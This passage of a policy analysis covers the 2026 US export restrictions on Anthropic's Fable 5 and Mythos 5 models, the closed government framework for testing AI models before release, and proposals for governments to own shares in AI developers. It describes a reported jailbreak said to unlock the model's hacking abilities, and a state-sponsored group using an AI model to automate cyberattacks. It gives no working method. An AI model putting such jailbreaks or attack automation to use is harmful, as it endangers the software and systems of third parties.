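Accounts of the jailbreak differ widely, and nobody has published the evidence that would settle which is right. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relates press reports suggesting that it opened up the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. It says that the letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic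 said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that it found other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time".

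He withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

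Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The second commitment probably matters most, because it gives the government some influence over releases that Anthropic had not yet planned, while the order itself was about two existing models.

### Is using a model an export?

American export rules mostly work through published lists. A company checks its product, destination and buyer against them to find out whether it needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department can also bypass the lists by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a named item. The requirement applies only to that company. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an is-informed letter.

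Technology can also be exported without leaving the country. If a firm in Texas shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to Canada, called a deemed export, so the letter could cover Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco. The rule also affects customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their internal tools and automated agents, because a foreign employee who never logs in to a restricted model may still reach it through software that passes requests along.

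Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

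Mayer Brown found gaps between these powers and how Lutnick used them. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. An earlier rule, from January 2025, covered model weights but not the models themselves, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

Remote access is the more serious problem. Fable 5's customers never get the weights. They send requests to a model running on computers they don't control, and receive its answers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The industry relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it treated remote use of Claude as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New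 Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use export law to control mere usage.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been concerned with the models' offensive output rather than with AI models in general. If a model writes working attack code for someone in Moscow, that code crosses the border. But this can't justify the whole order, which also stopped a Canadian from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as tidying up a spreadsheet.

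The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to explain. The military-intelligence rule applies to named countries, but the letter covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power today. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes writes an agency's existing power into law to settle an argument. If the bill passes, it would fix the weakest point in a future order like Lutnick's, but the government would still have to show that the model itself is a controlled item.

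### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to strike down the order and signalling that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The start-up makes litigation software, has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

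Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, as saying that the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the next developer to receive such a letter will have the same good arguments against it and face the same threat of criminal penalties if those arguments fail. A short order is also hard to challenge because it may end before a court can rule.

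### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It had already shown the government what the model could do, and it said officials had asked for the limited launch and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

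OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days, compared with 18 for the restrictions on Fable 5. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order. It had not yet launched, so no customers lost a product they were using, whereas Anthropic had to disrupt a service that people had built businesses on. Asking before launch also helps the government because the developer formally makes its own decision, which leaves no government letter for a customer like Legion to challenge.

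The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, though no document shows it. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to cooperate, including its Pentagon business and the chance that the officials were right about the risk.

### A real danger, handled badly

The administration had grounds for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. The company also said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that the public record supports a risk of diversion. The sequence in which Lutnick released the models also makes some sense on this view. Mythos 5 came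 back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could vet a short list of users but not the general public.

However, a ban by nationality is poorly suited to that danger. A Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account under his own name and passport, while a British hospital or a Canadian start-up would obey the rule and lose access. The timing is also awkward if the person close to Anthropic was right that the government approved Fable 5 and then restricted it within three days of launch. The government later let the model return worldwide, and Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. Lutnick's three published conditions are general promises that don't describe a fix, though there may have been a good one that had to stay secret.

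BIS had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category in the export lists, where the bureau could have published a control that applied to every developer above a stated technical threshold. Companies would then have known in advance what worried the government. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic, and the record mostly supports this.

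It is less clear whether officials went after Anthropic because they disliked it. The company was in court with the Pentagon over its blacklisting, and the administration had publicly attacked it for months. But a complaint about a technical matter from Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic, triggered the action. Officials met the company almost daily and settled within three weeks, whereas the Pentagon dispute remains unsettled. OpenAI, which has much better relations in Washington, also had to limit a launch two weeks later. Even the Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration's motives, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

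The best-supported account is that officials improvised a response to a genuine worry, using a legal theory that might not have survived in court. They may have treated Anthropic more harshly because they were hostile to it. The OpenAI case can't rule that out, because the two companies were at different stages of release and only one had a jailbreak report against it.

### Bargaining alone

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, argued in *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) that the "voluntary" order had created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, came to much the same conclusion. It warns that without public rules, a president could abuse the system by secretly making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's, or by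 holding up one company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. It offers these as hypotheticals and gives no evidence that either has happened.

Calling the system "licensing" makes it sound slightly fairer than it is, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, explains why developers give in to government pressure. No common standard governs what access a government should get to a model, so each company negotiates alone, and the government can more easily shape what the company sells. A company that has just become a supply-chain risk is in a particularly weak position to refuse. Being a trusted partner may also help a developer win government contracts, which gives rivals a reason to compete for official favour instead of resisting together.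 RUSI thinks a shared standard would give companies more political weight against the pressure, though it would not remove it.

RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's approach. The EU's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but it does so under public rules, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act. Under the American order, the threshold is classified and the government sees the model before anyone else.

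June's events fit RUSI's argument well. Anthropic and OpenAI each made a separate arrangement with Washington, and on 26 June both were giving access only to users the government had approved or at least knew about. But a shared standard would have helped OpenAI more than Anthropic. It might have given Altman a published procedure to cite when officials asked him to wait, but Anthropic would have needed a court or a clearer statute to protect it from a letter that threatened prosecution.

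### How review works now

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, and officials briefed invited companies on it three days later. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The executive order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

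The process therefore still broadly follows the June order. A developer asks whether its model is covered, gives the government access to it for up to 30 days, and agrees on early partners. Before the August briefing, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Outsiders don't know what standard a model must meet or what happens if it falls short. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose that they took part. Much of what is public comes from the developers. Altman, for instance, said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", a more positive assessment than he gave in June.

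On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and asked which organisations are trusted partners and what legal authority the government relies on. It then sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of them is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government is withholding it partly under the exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody has since classified at least part of the document.

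The review also affects foreign governments. Britain's AISI had usually tested leading American models before release. In September the National Cyber Director's office reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until American testers had finished (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official called this the policy for every new frontier model. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either American testers finished with that model early or the policy wasn't applied strictly from the start. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing with foreign governments as one of the issues the unpublished framework leaves unclear.

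On 29 September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, which relies on the companies to check themselves. Trump and six technology companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a one-page accord committing the companies to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

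## Governments as shareholders in their own AI companies

The US government gained its influence over release dates and customers without owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026, President Trump, two of his cabinet secretaries, OpenAI's chief executive and Senator Bernie Sanders all proposed or discussed giving the government shares.

Shares would bring the government money if the companies did well, and perhaps votes and inside information. The money would be the main change, since officials already test models before release and can threaten a developer with much worse than a hostile vote. But a government that owned shares could profit from allowing the early release of a risky model and lose billions by holding it back.

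### What the government got from Intel

In August 2025 the U.S. government took a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that, by Trump's account, he suggested the stake to Tan days later and Tan agreed.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the government agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion under existing chip-subsidy programmes in return for up to 433 million new shares at about $20 each. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains that Congress did not have to approve new money because the administration used leftover funds from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories.

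The US government holds ordinary voting shares in Intel, although OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Lutnick told CNBC they would be non-voting. But the Commerce Department has promised to vote as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would breach the deal, make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations under it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The department has no board seat and no information rights. It could not sell the shares for a year, and after that it may sell only through offerings spread among many buyers, which should stop it from handing a large block to a favoured investor.

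The exception for damage to the government relationship would matter more at an AI developer than at Intel. If the US government had held Anthropic shares in early 2026 on the same terms as its Intel stake, it might have been free to vote against the board on any shareholder proposal about military use.

The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. At a share price of $100, for example, the government would get $24 billion of stock for less than $5 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. That gives Intel a strong reason to keep its factories even though no official has a vote on the matter. A similar clause in an AI deal could penalise a developer for ending its military work or moving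 its data centres abroad.

The investment has done very well so far. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the stake was worth more than $50 billion after eight months, and Trump told Fortune that he "should have asked for more". The government lost roughly $10 billion on its earlier rescue of General Motors, in which it invested nearly $50 billion from 2008 for about 60 percent of the carmaker.

In the same filing, Intel warned its other shareholders that having the US government as a large owner could bring it under foreign subsidy laws or other restrictions. Intel made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. AI developers could face a similar problem, especially with foreign customers who already worry that an American order could cut off their access.

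### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. By June senior officials were discussing an arrangement in which AI companies would voluntarily give the government shares.

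The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a government-backed fund to hold 5 percent of each major American AI company, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. The fund was reportedly modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests state wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2025 each resident received $1,000.

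OpenAI's contribution alone, $42.6 billion, would come to $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, each person would get about $6 a year. The payment would be larger if every major company joined, but still well short of Alaska's.

The offer became public while officials were still deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who called the offer a "political move" to win favour with the administration. The pending decision gave OpenAI a reason to want favour, but the idea can't have come from the delay, because Altman had been pitching it for more than a year.

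Semafor reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government-seeded investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's plan would give families the shares, or at least the gains from them. If the government kept the shares in a fund, as Lutnick preferred, an official would have to decide how to vote them and when to sell. Neither secretary has published terms.

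It's also unclear what legal authority the government would use. Axios reports that a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress because there is no equivalent of the CHIPS Act money. Trump ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order can't create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

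### Sanders's 50 percent

Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced a much more drastic bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in shares, on AI companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.

The companies would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains. The forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, adds that the tax would apply to every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

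A seven-member commission would manage the shares and cast the votes. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety and another to a representative of labour.

The commission would also name directors to the board of every company in the fund. Unlike ordinary directors, they would have to promote worker welfare, public safety and the commission's other goals even when that hurt the company financially. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so, or sue private directors who voted with them.

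With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most proposals that need a majority but could not pass one without other shareholders' votes. This fits Sanders's comment to reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", reported in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The financial side of the plan is weaker. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and wants it to distribute 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 per American. But the fund would not be allowed to sell shares, so he expects the money to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many of them don't make a profit. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expects no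 normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

### Votes, directors and the right to sell

The proposals differ mostly in how much power the shares would carry, and for the administration's versions nobody has publicly settled the answer.

| Proposal | Votes | Directors | Who could sell | Would the state gain from lenient rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel deal, 2025 | Yes, but cast as the board recommends, with exceptions | None | Commerce Department, after a year, to many buyers | Yes |
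| OpenAI's 5% | No terms reported | No terms reported | No terms reported | Yes, across the industry if rivals joined |
| Treasury version | No terms reported | No terms reported | Perhaps the account holders | Families would gain, and they vote |
| Commerce version | No terms reported | No terms reported | Probably the fund's managers | Yes |
| Sanders's 50% | Half of all votes, cast by the commission | Commission names some | Nobody | Yes, though its directors must put other goals first |

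A 5 percent stake on Intel's terms would give the government almost no formal control over OpenAI, because the government would promise to be a passive investor. Sanders's plan would give the commission a veto over most major decisions, and the president would have considerable influence over who sits on the commission. The list from Congress and the limit on members from any one party would restrain a president who wanted to punish a particular company, but a president whose party also controlled Congress could still choose sympathetic commissioners.

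### Would an owner regulate leniently?

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to enforce safety rules if doing so reduced the value of its investment. For example, if a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose more than $4 billion on paper.

The pressure would come from politicians rather than from the staff who test models. Those staff would see none of that money, and a career official at the National Security Agency may not care about OpenAI's share price. Trump regularly boasts about the gains on Intel, and a president who does that has a personal reason to dislike a safety ruling that lowers the share price. Voters might also dislike such a ruling if they received a yearly cheque from the same companies.

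If the US government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it could make money by being strict with Anthropic and lenient with OpenAI. It already benefits when AI companies earn more, because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, but that tax applies to every profitable company, whichever one wins.

Altman's plan for equal stakes would largely remove that reason to favour one large developer over another. It would not help a start-up outside the fund, or a developer that gives its models away and competes with all the large developers. DeHaven told CBS News that the government would be a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

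Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that officials could use AI to watch citizens and enforce political conformity. His warning applies more to Sanders's bill than to a passive 5 percent stake. Even under the bill, officials would need to take several more steps before they could use AI this way, because the commission would have votes and board members but not the power to write a model's instructions. However, a government that wanted that power could get it more easily with half the votes.

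### The case for public ownership

Sanders's main argument is about fairness. Developers trained their models on books, songs, videos and conversations by millions of people who received nothing for it, so he thinks the public should own part of the result. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take half of companies that belong to somebody else. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't address the complaint about the training data.

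Governments also have a practical reason to prefer shares to taxes. A company that reinvests everything may report no profit for years and pay little income tax while its value rises by hundreds of billions of dollars. Shares let the public gain from that rise, but only if someone can sell them or borrow against them, and Sanders's bill forbids selling. In this respect, Lutnick's fund might do more for the public than Sanders's if it could sell its shares.

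Governments could share in AI companies' gains more simply, without owning shares. Some critics of state ownership have suggested that the companies pay a percentage of their pre-tax income, or a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process and developers charge for. Dario Amodei has written that taxes on the relevant companies could finance a universal basic income. Unlike shares, a tax would not give the government votes in a company or a reason to follow its share price.

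The other argument for government shareholding is that it would improve oversight. A handful of executives make decisions that could affect everyone's work and safety, and none of them answers to voters. A government-appointed director would hear about a dangerous release while the board could still change it, whereas a regulator usually hears only what the company must disclose. Under the current American review, even the testing is voluntary.

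A 5 percent stake without a board seat would not improve oversight. A stake large enough to help would also give the officials overseeing the companies a financial interest in them and a way to interfere for political reasons. Congress could get much of the benefit without the government owning shares, by giving a regulator the right to see test results and stop a release. The case for ownership is stronger as a way of sharing money.

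### Who refused, and where the talks stand

Apart from OpenAI, the industry showed little interest. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea in June, according to Semafor, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not discussed it with the White House. After the Financial Times report, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join OpenAI's fund.

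Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, called the proposal a "head-scratcher", and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, was sceptical too. Some critics wanted more, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who dismissed the voluntary offers as "tip money" and said the government should take half.

In an interview with Time on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. When asked about the government taking shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). No company has since announced such an agreement.

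By late November Trump had turned to Nvidia. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the chipmaker, though he had not raised the idea with the company. Financial disclosures show that Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, which complicates the idea. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

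Sanders's bill has made no visible progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and a referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so he would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, which may help him get a hearing, but Trump could veto the bill if it passed. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the administration's existing stakes, which now cover 41 companies by Cato's count.

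### How much a small Chinese stake reveals

A Chinese state fund has reportedly put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose cheap, openly available models surprised American competitors in early 2025. At the reported valuation of 350 billion yuan, the fund would own 0.28 percent of the company. OpenAI offered the US government a percentage stake nearly 18 times as large.

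If the fund holds ordinary shares, its 0.28 percent stake is too small to elect a director or block a decision. A contract could give it more power, but the percentage wouldn't show that. Reuters reported that in 2021 a state-backed entity held only 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary but could appoint one of its three directors. The Chinese state often takes small stakes with special rights like this, known as golden shares, in the unit that holds a company's important licences.

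A golden share is only part of the state's power over a Chinese developer. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The founder's hedge fund was financing DeepSeek at the time, so any pressure on its staff did not depend on a government shareholding.

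China went further with Manus, a company that had tried to leave the country. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Its founders started it in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with its rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

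The Chinese government used its regulatory powers throughout, and could apply them to Manus even though the company had an office in Singapore. The founders' presence in China probably mattered more than who owned the company's shares.

China is now writing some of this power into published rules. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese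 AI* (2026).

The exemption for published work matters a great deal to DeepSeek, which publishes its models for free. The rules would cause more difficulty for a company that wanted to follow Manus to Singapore, since moving an agent's technology there could itself require a licence.

The draft is milder in one respect than what Washington did in June, because it leaves out foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered such use. China also published its list as a proposal before the controls took effect, while Washington gave Anthropic no such notice.

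## Foreign state investors in American AI companies

The Gulf monarchies have used their great wealth to buy stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They have no authority to give orders to American companies, whereas the US and Chinese governments can give orders to the AI developers on their own territory.

### Who holds what

Among foreign state investors, MGX has the widest holdings in American AI companies. The Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI, according to Semafor.

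| Investor | Developer | Known investments | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion in 2026, and the stock market listing | Undisclosed, but worth more than $20 billion |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment | Undisclosed |
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round | Undisclosed |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Joined a $13 billion round in September 2025 | Undisclosed |
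| QIA | xAI | Investor | Undisclosed |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Announced an investment in February 2026 | $3 billion at the time |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Three rounds in under a year | About $15 billion at the listing price |

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the closing price on 19 November, the day Anthropic listed. That gain equals about 1.5 percent of the roughly $1.3 trillion that Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth at that price, and MGX's stake must be larger because its value also includes what MGX paid for the shares. MGX probably held less than 5 percent before the listing, because the prospectus would otherwise have had to name it.

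GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, holds a similar stake of about 1.4 percent. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) also lists a second Abu Dhabi investor, ADIC, among the company's backers.

SpaceX absorbed xAI and went public in June 2026, so the Gulf funds that bought stakes in xAI now own a small part of a much larger company that Elon Musk controls.

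### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic gained its first large Gulf shareholder through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that owned a stake in the company. FTX collapsed in 2022, and in March 2024 its administrators arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a firm associated with Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. ATIC took 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Anthropic therefore treated Saudi Arabia differently from the United Arab Emirates, although both are Gulf monarchies. The proceeds of the sale went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

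The shares ATIC bought would now be worth roughly $14 billion, based on the value of DAMAC's holding. DAMAC, a private Dubai property group, bought about 1.67 million shares in the same sale, and ATIC bought almost ten times as many. Forbes values DAMAC's whole Anthropic holding at $1.9 billion and traces nearly three-quarters of it to FTX, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. It isn't clear whether Mubadala kept ATIC's shares, sold them or passed them to MGX.

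In July 2025, Dario Amodei told his staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would itself seek money from the UAE and Qatar. His main reason was the amount of capital available in the Middle East, which he put at $100 billion or more. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. For comparison, investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March.

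Amodei conceded that the investments would enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he was "not thrilled" about it. He had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

He tried to raise the money without giving investors any say over the company. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic would look for "narrowly scoped", "purely financial" investment. But he worried that even the prospect of joining future rounds could give investors "soft power". He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

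The Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and took part in its $65 billion round that May.

In June, *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, accused Anthropic of a double standard and of being as calculating as its competitors. Anthropic had published a policy paper calling it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. The policy paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a repressive dictatorship, owned part of Anthropic.

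Amodei had answered the charge of hypocrisy in his 2025 memo. He thought a company could consistently argue that nobody should do something, then reluctantly do it once that argument had failed and its competitors were going ahead. He also saw taking money as different from building large training clusters in the Gulf, which he opposed because it would put the technology itself within reach of authoritarian governments. MGX said the May round would expand computing capacity for Claude and support safety research.

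Amodei's distinction is reasonable, since owning shares doesn't let an investor in Abu Dhabi run Claude on its own computers. But it doesn't answer Biddle's complaint about the policy paper. A company that publicly warns about the danger of authoritarian states could have told readers that it had taken money from one. Biddle's argument is about consistency, however, and the article is not evidence that Abu Dhabi has changed anything Anthropic does.

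### What a billion dollars buys

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the May 2026 round. That figure includes the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), so an investor's share is its payment divided by $965 billion. An investment of $1 billion bought about 0.1 percent of the company, and a 5 percent stake would have cost about $48 billion. An investor who supplied the round's entire $65 billion would have received only 6.7 percent.

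Investors have committed $49 billion to MGX's first fund. The whole amount would have been just about enough to buy 5 percent of Anthropic.

DAMAC's chairman says that Anthropic was valued at $18 billion when he bought shares from FTX in 2024. At that valuation, $1 billion would have bought more than 5 percent of the company, and ATIC's $500 million bought nearly 3 percent, although later share issues have reduced that stake. A state that wants a large holding in an AI developer therefore has to invest early, and the next opportunity is probably at a little-known start-up. Companies at that stage also need money most and are least able to refuse conditions.

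### Why shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust

On their first day on the Nasdaq exchange, Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17, up from an offer price of $83. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
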